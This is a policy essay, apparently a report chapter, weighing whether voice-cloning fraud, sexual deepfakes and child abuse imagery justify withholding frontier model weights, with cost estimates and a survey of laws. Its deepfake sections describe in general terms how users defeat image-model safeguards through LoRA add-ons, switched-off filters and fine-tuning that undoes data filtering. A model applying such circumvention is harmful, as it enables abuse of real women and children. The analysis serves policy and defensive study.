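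Liability has the same problem. A law could make a cloning service pay if it lets customers copy a voice without consent, which would give the four services with a tick-box a reason to adopt better safeguards. Such a law would be much harder to apply to a free model that strangers have copied. Existing law mostly targets the people who carry out the fraud and the companies that help them. After the Biden call, US authorities fined the consultant $6 million and the phone company that carried it $1 million. The FTC has filed 12 cases and recovered more than $70 million under a rule against impersonation that took effect in April 2024, according to Quartz (2026). That is about 2% of what people reported losing to impostors in 2025 alone.

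So the remedies are far from complete, and fraud losses are still rising. But most of the remedies could be stronger, and none requires giving up the benefits of open models.

### Would withholding weights help?

Fraud clearly meets only the first of the four conditions for withholding weights. The harm is serious, though spread across many separate losses.

The second condition, that released weights add to the harm, is plausible but unproven. Open models probably add little to phishing and romance scams, because closed models will write a friendly message for anybody. They may add more to voice cloning, since a scammer can clone any number of voices in private, without an account. This will matter more if commercial services start checking consent properly, because a scammer refused by ElevenLabs could use a model like VibeVoice instead.

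Fraud doesn't meet the third condition. Withholding the next frontier model wouldn't remove the small speech models that people already have, and a rule with a size threshold wouldn't cover new ones. A rule could instead cover speech models of any size but, for example, let developers publish a model with ready-made voices if they held back the encoder that copies new ones. Microsoft's later half-billion-parameter VibeVoice model came with ready-made voices. Such a rule would sacrifice much less than a ban, though it would also come too late for the cloning models already in circulation.

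The fourth condition also fails, because delaying a suspicious payment protects the victim whether the voice on the phone came from an open model, a closed one or a person.

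## How much do sexual deepfakes depend on open models?

Sexual deepfakes depend on open models much more than scams do. A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake image or video that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act without their consent. Most companies that run closed image generators try to block requests for them, so since 2022 people who want them have mostly used open models. But in January 2026 Grok, a closed chatbot service, also produced sexualised images on an enormous scale when its owner allowed it.

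### How open image models took the lead

People made fake nudes with photo-editing software long before AI could, but it took skill and time. In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, one of the first models to turn a written description into a convincing photograph. OpenAI kept it closed, filtered sexual images out of the training data, blocked explicit requests and celebrity names, and suspended suspicious users. These safeguards were imperfect, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 to make sexual images of particular people on a large scale.

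Four months later the company Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a model of the same kind. It came with a filter for sexual content that users could switch off, and with licence terms that nobody could enforce. Stability AI had trained it on a huge collection of web images that included a lot of pornography.

At first people mostly used the model to make fakes of celebrities, whose faces it could already generate. Then they began to customise it with small add-on files, usually called LoRAs (for "low-rank adaptation"). These contain extra weights that steer the model's output towards one style, subject or person without changing the original model. Making an add-on for a particular face takes only a few photographs and a home computer, so anyone with pictures on social media can become a target. Programmers then built "nudify" apps on top of open models, and people can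 use these apps without knowing anything about AI.

Many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers. In a 2024 survey, 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of somebody connected with their school. In South Korea that year, people in Telegram networks shared thousands of fakes of people from more than 200 schools, universities and military units. Over 80% of the people police eventually arrested were teenagers.

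### What the Oxford study counted

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted models that people had customised to imitate real individuals. By the end of 2024, Civitai, a popular site for sharing image generators, had 34,439 models that their uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times. About 80% were LoRAs. Some imitated little-known people, including an Instagram user with fewer than 10,000 followers.

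The researchers then went through more than 15,000 variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged that about 2,080 of the variants imitated a real person, and 96% of these people were women. They found no mention of consent in the descriptions.

The Oxford study didn't count sexual images, and the researchers chose not to generate any. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit one. Some people presumably used the rest for jokes or fan art. But Civitai banned sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to hide what a model was for, and some hinted at it in their descriptions anyway. The study also missed anything shared privately.

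Uploads jumped in August 2024, when the company Black Forest Labs released its Flux model, and by December 44% of the new Flux add-ons on Civitai imitated real people. People already had Stable Diffusion, an older open model, so the release of a better one evidently still made a difference.

### Child abuse imagery

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery online and works to get it removed. Its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-made images and videos as realistic child abuse in 2025, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 in 2024. They put 65% of the videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of the criminal videos made without AI.

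The rise in videos probably overstates how fast the problem grew. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the IWF's totals depend partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. Reports containing such imagery rose much less, from 193 to 491, according to the IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). A few large collections could account for many of the videos. Still, there were almost no such videos the year before, and the IWF links the increase to the many open video models that appeared in 2025.

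These pictures harm real children even when nobody photographed the abuse they show. Offenders have trained add-on files on images of known victims. One victim, whom the IWF calls Olivia, is now in her twenties, and her abuse ended when she was eight. Anyone with a file trained on her images can keep making new pictures of her. In December 2025, analysts found 202 customised models on one dark-web forum, including some that imitated identified victims.

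The IWF calls open models "the tool of choice" for offenders who make this material. On some forums, offenders warn each other against hosted services because the company could trace them, and moderators ban members who try to use one. This is unusually direct evidence that released weights add to a harm, since offenders give the lack of supervision as their reason for choosing open models. But Indicator reports that, according to the IWF, people also used Grok's own app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13.

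The training data of the early open models also contained abuse images. In December 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford, found them in LAION-5B, the public collection of web images from which Stability AI had trained Stable Diffusion. The organisation behind the collection published a cleaned version in August 2024, but models trained on the original are still in common use. Removing those images wouldn't have stopped the abuse, because a model that has learned about children and about sexual activity from separate pictures can combine the two. Thiel's discovery is also a small point in favour of openness. He could search LAION-5B because it was public, and outsiders have no comparable way to check what a closed developer trained on.

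### What happened with Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which also owns the social network X. Users can publicly ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, report that requests to undress women and children surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before.

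Three groups estimated how many were sexual:

| Who counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | two AI models sorted 525,000 images, with some checks by hand | at least 41%, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | random sample of 20,000 images | 65%, or just over 3 million, were sexualised, including about 23,000 of children |
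| AI Forensics | more than 20,000 images | 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger |

The last row comes from AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). The estimates vary partly because the groups defined the category differently. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, and it extrapolated its figure for children from 101 images. Even the lowest figure is very large. By comparison, one of the biggest forums for sexual deepfakes held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023, although those were generally more explicit than a picture of someone in a bikini.

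Keeping a model's weights private doesn't prevent sexual deepfakes if the company doesn't try to stop them. xAI had deliberately allowed its video generator to produce sexual content some months earlier. DALL-E 2 and Grok were both closed, so the difference between them was in their safeguards.

The Grok estimates don't show that closed services now cause more of the harm than open models. Researchers could count Grok's images because Grok posted them in public, but nobody can count the images people make on their own computers. If one in ten of the downloads in the Oxford study each led to ten sexual images, that would be about 15 million images over two years, several times the highest estimate for Grok. The assumption could easily be too high or too low.

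Grok's owner could also change it. On 8 January X limited image-making through the Grok account to paying users, which sharply reduced the number of images, and about a week later it barred requests for real people in revealing clothing. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States had a company to investigate. But Grok had already made millions of images before the controls came in, and in late January Conger and colleagues found that its app and website still let people make sexual content in private. Keeping weights private lets a company stop abuse, but this helps victims only if the company acts or a government makes it act.

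### What the law covers

The US Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required websites and apps that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. They must also remove known identical copies (FTC, 2026). The civil penalty for platforms is $53,088 per violation, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026).

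The Act deals with images once somebody has posted them. It doesn't stop people making them, and it doesn't cover a site that hosts a customised model, because a model isn't an intimate image. The IWF noted in March 2026 that no US federal law explicitly made it a crime to build a generator of child abuse images, though prosecutors can charge people who use one to depict a real child. Some state laws go further. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake if the developer had no reasonable safeguards.

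Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply "a thing" made or adapted for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition includes programs and electronic information, so it should cover an add-on file trained for the purpose. A hosting company has a defence if it didn't know what it was storing and removed the file promptly once it did. These provisions were not yet in force in late August 2026. According to a UK government summary, the Act also makes it a crime to make or supply "nudification tools". The Act provides for authorised bodies to test whether an AI model's safeguards against abuse imagery work, because testers would otherwise probably risk committing an offence themselves.

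The British offence probably doesn't apply to the developer of a general image model, because the model wasn't made for abuse, but the European Union's new ban could. The ban applies from 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It covers AI systems designed to make child abuse imagery or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that it also covers general systems that will foreseeably make such images and lack reasonable safeguards.

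The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists measures a provider might take, such as cleaning the training data, and mentions open-source releases when it discusses what corrections are reasonable. Publishing an image generator with no protection could therefore be illegal in the EU. The law is less clear when a developer adds protection and a user removes it. Safeguards have to allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification", and regulators will have to decide whether training a small add-on file counts as a significant modification.

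The EU ban would also not cover much of what Grok produced in January. It excludes pictures of adults that show no intimate parts or sexual act, so it would usually allow a fake of a woman in a bikini.

All these laws apply to images, to tools made for abuse, or to image generators without safeguards. None restricts the weights of frontier models.

### Would withholding weights help?

Nobody can recall Stable Diffusion or the thousands of add-ons built for it, because people have copies on their own computers.

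Kamachee and colleagues disagree with people who conclude that safeguards on new models are pointless too. They compare the problem to digital piracy. Determined people can always find a free copy, but one study found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and a modest obstacle may deter them. This argument is weaker when a nudify app does the technical work for them. Laws against the apps matter more in that case, although fewer good open models should make the apps worse too.

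Their best evidence comes from Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2, released in November 2022. Civitai lists 37,075 sexual variants of version 1 and only 186 of version 2. Users complained that version 2 was useless for sexual content, and Stability AI appears to have trained on adult images again for its next major version, which has 19,015 sexual variants.

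The drop from 37,075 sexual variants to 186 exaggerates what the filtering achieved. Kamachee and colleagues report a ratio of sexual to other variants of 0.49 for version 1 and 0.20 for version 2, which implies roughly 76,000 non-sexual variants of version 1 and only about 930 of version 2. Most people didn't adopt version 2 for anything, perhaps because it was worse at other things, such as imitating artists. The sexual share of variants fell by about half, from about 33% to 17%. People who wanted sexual images could also keep using version 1, so the filter may not have reduced the total number of such images much. It could have made a bigger difference if they had had no unfiltered model to return to.

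Filtering looks weaker still against child sexual abuse imagery. Cretu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, tested the removal of images of children from the training data. As a harmless stand-in for abuse imagery, they asked models for a picture of a child wearing glasses. When the filter missed even a small percentage of the children, users needed only a few more attempts to get the picture. Even after perfect filtering, further training restored the ability. They concluded that current filtering methods give closed models limited protection and open models none, and that filtering makes a model worse at depicting children for innocent purposes.

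These findings can both be right, because Cretu and colleagues asked whether a determined person can get round a filter, while the Stable Diffusion figures reflect what large numbers of ordinary users bothered to do. Offenders on the forums the IWF examined already swap training data and customised models, so a filter would probably delay them only briefly. It might do more to discourage a fifteen-year-old who wants to humiliate a classmate.

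Developers' choices could still make the most difference in video, because the models are newer and fewer. Kamachee and colleagues searched for ten popular families of open video models on Reddit and Civitai in late 2025, and found that four turned up disproportionately in sexual material. They assumed that a model's use for sexual content in general is a fair guide to its use for nonconsensual content, which may not be exactly right. The ten developers had published very little about preventing abuse. None reported testing what its model would do after someone fine-tuned it for sexual content, and only one replied, briefly, when the researchers wrote to ask. The developer of one of the four families did report filtering its data, but only in a single sentence, so such a claim isn't worth much without details.

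Hosting sites can also act without any restriction on release. In May 2025, under pressure from new laws and payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Users soon reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, where some stayed up for nearly five months despite removal requests and a policy against them. Hugging Face failed to enforce its policy, but sites can improve their enforcement. The Oxford researchers found no models on either site made for realistic pictures of minors, which Civitai strictly prohibited, and they took this as a sign that enforcement can work. Offenders can still trade files on the dark web, but a schoolboy is less likely to find them there.

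Sexual deepfakes therefore meet the first two conditions for withholding weights more clearly than hacking or fraud does, because the harm is grave and open models have plainly added to it. The case for withholding frontier language models fails the other two conditions. Withholding them would leave the image generators in circulation, and moderating hosting sites and banning abusive tools would be much less burdensome. Kamachee and colleagues themselves argue that developers can substantially reduce the harm without a ban on powerful open-weight models.

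There is a better argument for delaying any new image or video generator, whatever its size, that is clearly more realistic than those people can already download. Its developer could remove sexual material from the training data, test what the model does after fine-tuning, and publish the weights once it has evidence that the model is hard to misuse. Otherwise, it could offer the model as a closed service with better safeguards than Grok had.

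## Can many smaller harms justify withholding frontier weights?

Many smaller harms could justify withholding frontier weights, but only if doing so would prevent enough of the harm. Scams and sexual deepfakes have hurt many people, but most of them would probably have been hurt even without the newest open-weight language models.

Diffuse harms consist of many separate injuries, each too small to count as a catastrophe. Laws on frontier AI mostly leave them out. These laws set a catastrophic threshold, defined as a number of deaths or an amount of damage in one event, and make special rules only for models that might exceed it. The opposing view is that ten thousand people who each lose their savings have lost as much as the victims of one disaster with the same total cost, so a law that covers only the disaster leaves out most of the damage.

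### Where the law draws the line

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". California enacted a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. SB 53 and the RAISE Act (final text in New York State Senate, *S. 8828*) mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and neither bans publishing weights.

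| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People harmed | "mass casualties", with no number | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than 50 killed or seriously injured |
| Damage | at least $500 million | more than $1 billion | more than $1 billion |
| Do separate attacks add up? | yes, for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure | no, the harm must come from a single incident | no, the harm must come from a single incident |
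| Does a cyberattack count if a person supervises it? | yes, on critical infrastructure | no | no |

The numbers in these laws are fairly arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California Assembly analysis. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York dropped its own term, "critical harm", and adopted California's definition. New York also specified that a fall in a company's share value doesn't count as damage.

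The last row of the table matters more than the figures. SB 53 and the RAISE Act count a model's expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. They count a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human supervision. So once biology and the other weapons are set aside, the definition covers only what a model does unsupervised or after escaping control. If a gang used a model to plan and run a ransomware attack that cost $2 billion, the attack would fall outside the definition as long as the gang supervised the model throughout.

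Both laws cover fraud, as "theft by false pretense", but again only if nobody supervises the model and one incident causes more than $1 billion in losses. The FBI recorded 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with an average loss of about $40,000, so a single scam would need about 25,000 average victims to qualify. Neither law's list of covered conduct includes sexual deepfakes. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions bias, misinformation and privacy as other problems that SB 53 largely doesn't address, and Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* contrasts the RAISE Act with the many state laws on discrimination and consumer deception.

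### Reasons for a high line

People can learn from small harms while those harms are still happening, which is one reason to treat catastrophes differently. In March 2025 an elderly home buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a fraudster's account, and the FBI had it frozen. A month later a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier case, the bank that received the money questioned the transfer, and the city's bank could recall it. If a released model makes a catastrophe possible, the first event does the damage before anyone can learn from it, and the developer can't withdraw the model afterwards.

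Attribution should also be easier for one large event than for many small ones. Investigators can spend months on a single attack and may find the model on the attacker's machines, but nobody will investigate each of 22,364 complaints that way. The difference is smaller than it sounds, though, since Google studied an AI-made exploit closely and still couldn't tell which model had written it.

The strongest reason for a high threshold, it seems to me, is that it keeps the state's power to block publication for rare cases. If a large yearly total of harm were enough to stop somebody publishing a general-purpose tool, very few tools would be safe from restriction. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) reports that cryptocurrency featured in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, almost 13 times the AI-related total. It also quotes a Federal Trade Commission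 finding that people lost far more to scams on Facebook than to scams by text or email. If total losses were the test, a government should restrict cryptocurrency and Facebook long before it restricts model weights.

Limiting rules to frontier models keeps the number of regulated companies small. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *SB 53 FAQs* reports that in 2025 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained one, and puts the cost of such a training run in the high tens of millions of dollars. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, written in support of the earlier bill, similarly said that the bill would affect only models costing over $100 million and that developers could still publish weights after testing.

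### Reasons against it

The simplest objection is that victims lose just as much when their losses are separate. Victims reported $20.9 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, about twenty times SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe.

Many diffuse harms are also irreversible for their victims. When the FBI contacted victims of cryptocurrency scams in 2025, it referred 38 of them to a specialist for suicide intervention. People over 60 lost an average of $38,500 per complaint, and many of them have no working years left to earn it back. A sexual deepfake can resurface for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

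A rule about single incidents can also produce odd results, since one attack costing $1.1 billion would trigger it but thirty attacks costing $900 million each would not. The diffuse harms are already happening, whereas the argument about catastrophes relies on forecasts. Someone who wants evidence before restricting anything should therefore find it easier to take fraud seriously than a cyberattack that nobody has yet carried out.

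Governments regulate many diffuse harms. They set speed limits, for example, even though most fatal crashes kill one or two people. But speed limits directly target a cause of those deaths. Withholding frontier weights is harder to justify as a way to reduce fraud because its effect would be less direct. Andrew Gounardes, the New York state senator who sponsored the RAISE Act, has a separate bill for scams. In a statement published by the Consumer Federation of America (2026), he said the bill would stop platforms from recommending fraudulent content and make them enforce their own anti-fraud policies. The federation is suing Meta over scam advertisements. Its report lists several remedies, but withholding model weights isn't among them.

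I think diffuse harms should count, and the useful question is how much of that harm a particular restriction would prevent.

### Working out the harm avoided from fraud

A simple formula gives a rough answer:

harm avoided per year = L × a × o × w

- L is the yearly loss.
- a is the share of that loss in which criminals used AI.
- o is the share of the AI-related loss in which they relied on open models.
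- w is the share of *that* loss which would stop if developers withheld frontier weights. It excludes scams that would go ahead with an older open model, a closed one or no AI.

The first two terms have a source. The FBI's total for 2025 was $20.877 billion, of which $893 million, or 4.3%, was AI-related. The last two are assumptions, because nobody has measured them. Suppose criminals relied on open models in 30% of the AI-related losses, and that withholding frontier weights would stop 10% of those. The result is

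$20.877 billion × 0.043 × 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ $27 million a year.

The 30% is a little above the share of ordinary use that goes to open models, which was about 20% on one large platform in 2025. The 10% is probably generous, given how well a two-year-old model writes a scam email. Changing these two assumptions changes the answer a great deal:

| Share relying on open models (o) | w = 1% | w = 10% | w = 50% |
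|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.9 million | $9 million | $45 million |
| 30% | $2.7 million | $27 million | $134 million |
| 60% | $5.4 million | $54 million | $268 million |

Even if every AI-related scam in the FBI's figures had relied on open frontier models, and withholding the weights had stopped them all, victims would have saved $893 million. That is slightly less than SB 53's $1 billion damage threshold for a catastrophe.

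The FBI's figures are too low because most victims never file a complaint. The Consumer Federation of America multiplies them by 7.1, since a 2017 government survey found that only about 14% of fraud victims reported the fraud to law enforcement (1 ÷ 0.14 ≈ 7.1). This would raise the $27 million to about $190 million. The multiplier may be too high for dollar losses, since somebody who lost $200,000 is presumably more likely to report it than somebody who lost $200. But the federation considers 7.1 conservative, because some studies find that only 4 or 5% of victims report.

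The AI share is probably too low as well, since victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI. In the extreme case that criminals used AI in half of the federation's estimated $148 billion in fraud losses, withholding weights would save $2.2 billion a year if the last two terms stayed the same. But those terms should change, because criminals using AI that widely must often be using it for minor jobs, such as correcting their English, in scams that would go ahead anyway. With w at 1%, the saving falls to about $220 million.

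### The same sum for a rare cyberattack

For a rare event, the yearly loss is the cost of the event times the chance that it happens in a given year. All the numbers in this example are assumptions. Suppose an AI-driven cyberattack would cost $1 billion, the line in SB 53, and has a 10% chance of happening each year. Suppose too that the attackers would rely on open weights half the time, and that withholding the newest weights would stop half of those attacks. The share involving AI is 1, because the example concerns only AI-driven attacks. The harm avoided is

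$1 billion × 0.10 × 1 × 0.50 × 0.50 = $25 million a year,

almost the same as for fraud.

| Cost of the attack | 1% chance a year | 10% chance a year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $2.5 million | $25 million |
| $10 billion (about the cost of the NotPetya worm of 2017) | $25 million | $250 million |
| $100 billion | $250 million | $2.5 billion |

The two sums differ mainly because they assume that withholding would stop half of the hacking attacks but only a tenth of the fraud. That seems reasonable, because a small difference in a model's ability can matter a great deal in hacking, whereas a scammer loses very little by using last year's model. In Anthropic's tests on Windows, one model built eight complete exploits and a slightly weaker one built none.

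Different assumptions could easily make either estimate the larger one. The fraud estimate starts from a known total and becomes less certain with each step. The cyberattack estimate is uncertain from the start, because there is no good way to tell a 1% yearly chance from a 10% one. Its $25 million a year is also an average of very uneven losses, with nothing for perhaps nine years and then a $1 billion loss that might close hospitals. Most people would pay more than $25 million a year to avoid that, just as they pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim. This is a good reason to give catastrophes extra weight, but not to ignore diffuse harms.

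### What users would lose

These sums mean little without an estimate of what restriction would cost. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, studied OpenRouter, a service through which businesses buy access to many models and which handles just under 1% of the market. From May to September 2025, open models processed about 20% of the text on OpenRouter but earned about 4% of the revenue, because they cost 87% less on average than closed models.

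The study's best-known number is $24.8 billion a year. MIT Sloan correctly describes this as what the world *could* save by moving work from closed models to open ones, not what open models save already. Nagle and Yue looked for closed models that scored worse than an open one and cost more. The open model Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 got far more use. Nagle and Yue calculated that switching would have saved customers about 70% of their spending, and scaled this up to a world market they estimated at $35.1 billion.

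But customers didn't switch, perhaps because they trusted the closed companies more or found moving too much trouble. A rule on publishing weights wouldn't take away savings that customers aren't making, though it might prevent them later. Part of the $24.8 billion would also be a transfer from closed developers to their customers.

The reverse calculation gives a better figure for the current value of open models. Nagle and Yue estimated that users of open models would have paid $350 million to $1.23 billion more a year if they'd had to move to the cheapest closed model that was at least as good.

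Withholding *frontier* weights would cost users only part of that, since they would keep the models they already have. If it cost them a tenth, they would lose $35 million to $123 million a year. The central estimates of harm avoided, $27 million for fraud and $25 million for the $1 billion cyberattack, add up to $52 million. That is within the range of losses, so on these assumptions the restriction might or might not be worthwhile. A 10% annual chance of an attack on the scale of NotPetya would tip the balance towards restriction.

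The estimated cost to users is probably too low. Nagle and Yue leave out models that people run on their own machines or fine-tune, as well as image and video generators, and they say the missing benefits could be larger than the ones they measured. Cheap open models may also hold down the price of closed ones. If closed prices would be 1% higher without them, the cost to users rises by about $340 million a year. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds benefits that don't show up in prices. For instance, a search-and-rescue drone can't wait for an answer from a distant data centre, and a model running on the drone keeps working when the connection fails. But the FBI's dollar totals also leave out the distress that fraud causes, and no dollar figure here covers sexual deepfakes.

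### Small models, big models

The last two terms of the formula, o and w, can differ widely. For sexual deepfakes, o is high but w is close to zero, because withholding the next frontier language model would leave existing image generators in circulation. A frontier rule also wouldn't cover voice-cloning models, which are far too small. When w is close to zero, the product is very small even if o and the initial harm are large.

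Lowering SB 53's size threshold might not bring in a program that only clones voices, because the law covers only foundation models. It defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A rule broad enough to include a voice-cloning program would also cover students, hobbyists and small companies, and the existing copies would remain. The legislature acknowledged part of this problem in SB 53's findings, where it wrote that models behind the frontier may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

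Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* argues that the companies that provide access to models are often best placed to detect and stop abuse. Relying on them makes sense for large open models, which most people rent from a host. It does little about abuse of a voice cloner running on a laptop, which banks and phone companies are better placed to address.

Cyberattack is the exception, because better models make attacks more effective and the harm ranges from small to very large. The FBI received more than 3,600 complaints about ransomware in 2025, over 2,000 of them from critical infrastructure such as hospitals and factories. Reported losses came to only $32 million. The FBI calls that figure artificially low because it usually omits lost business, wages and equipment, and some victims report no loss at all. Even so, hardly any of these attacks can have caused losses near $1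 billion. An open model that was much better at hacking could increase both the number of such attacks and the chance of an enormous one.

Counting only a single enormous harm therefore understates the case for restriction in the one area where restriction might work. SB 1047 would have counted the combined damage from a "series of cyberattacks" on critical infrastructure toward its $500 million threshold. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require the damage to come from a single incident, a term neither law defines. If criminals used one model and one software flaw to break into 300 hospitals, a court might have to decide whether that was one incident or 300.

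## Would the rules of 2023 to 2025 have been justified without biology?

Most of the rules of 2023 to 2025 would have been justified without biology, because they only asked developers to test their models or to report on them. The danger of AI-assisted hacking was enough reason for that, even when the evidence was thin. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and the EU AI Act went further. Each could stop a developer from publishing a model's weights, and in 2024 there was little evidence, in biology or elsewhere, that any model warranted this.

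| Measure | What it asked of someone publishing weights | Grounds besides biology | Could it block publication? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | report training plans and test results | cyberattack, evasion of human control | no |
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | test, add safeguards, hire auditors | cyberattack, serious crimes by unsupervised models | yes |
| US export rule (January 2025, dropped in May) | nothing | cyberattack, mass surveillance | no |
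| EU AI Act (in force) | test, reduce risks, report incidents | cyberattack, loss of control, manipulation | yes, for the most capable models |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act (2025) | publish safety plans, report incidents | crimes by unsupervised models, loss of control | no |

### Why a testing rule needs less evidence

A rule that blocks publication has to meet all four conditions, but a testing rule is much less restrictive. If withholding frontier weights costs users $35 million to $123 million a year, which is probably an underestimate, it must cut the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 3.5 to 12.3 percentage points to break even. Epoch AI spent a little over $100,000 testing whether GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox. If a full set of such tests costs $1 million, it breaks even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing the same disaster.

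This calculation slightly overstates the value of testing, because a test prevents harm only if somebody acts on a bad result. A rule with no power to delay a release therefore relies on the developer's conscience or fear of being sued. Testing also requires time and legal advice, which are harder for a university to provide than for Meta.

Much of the disagreement is about who bears the burden of proof. Özcan and colleagues, who favour releasing models in tiers, want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can control its risks. They argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't show that open models are safe, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. The US government took the opposite view in 2024 and wanted strong evidence before restricting anything. Özcan and colleagues' view is most persuasive for irreversible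 harms.

### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI (Federal Register, 2023) defines a "dual-use foundation model" as a large general-purpose model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards, so the government had already accepted that users might remove them.

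Companies building such models had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government wrote its own testing guidance, the red-teaming requirement covered any results companies had on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. If a company had never tested its model for hacking, it had nothing to report on that subject. The rules also let companies publish the weights as soon as they had reported.

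Only part of the reporting requirement in the 2023 US executive order on AI depended on biology. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Without biology, the lower threshold would have no purpose. The order dealt with sexual deepfakes separately by asking for a study of ways to prevent them, which was sensible because the image models involved were too small to meet its definition of a "dual-use foundation model".

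*Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called the order's use of the Defense Production Act to regulate commercial AI unprecedented. It also questioned whether a count of computing operations captures what a model can do. These are fair criticisms of the order's legal basis and its threshold, but they don't show that the reports were useless. In 2023 hacking was a plausible danger, and the government had no other reliable way to learn what companies had found. The case for requiring the reports is stronger now that an open-weight model can build working browser attacks.

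President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A June 2026 order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), offers companies a voluntary way to give the government early access to their models.

### The advice to monitor

Biden's order also asked for advice on open weights. NTIA responded in July 2024, after 332 public comments, with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The agency considered restricting weights, monitoring the risks, and leaving open models alone or promoting them, and it recommended monitoring.

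Biology did little to shape that advice. NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological or similar weapons than the internet did. It called the added risk from hacking unclear, because attackers already had free tools such as Metasploit, a security-testing kit, and might not find switching worth the effort. NTIA thought the largest near-term gain for attackers might be in phishing. It described loss of control as speculative and didn't examine it in depth, because AI agents couldn't yet carry out complex tasks on their own.

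Caleb Withers, of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, had argued for more caution in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (2024). He pointed out that a state's hackers might have collections of exploits that no AI company has, and could fine-tune a downloaded model on them, so the developer's own tests would understate the danger. He also rejected the comparison with open-source software. Publishing ordinary code lets more people find and fix its bugs, but nobody can read a model's weights that way, and the main worry is what the user will do with a model that works perfectly.

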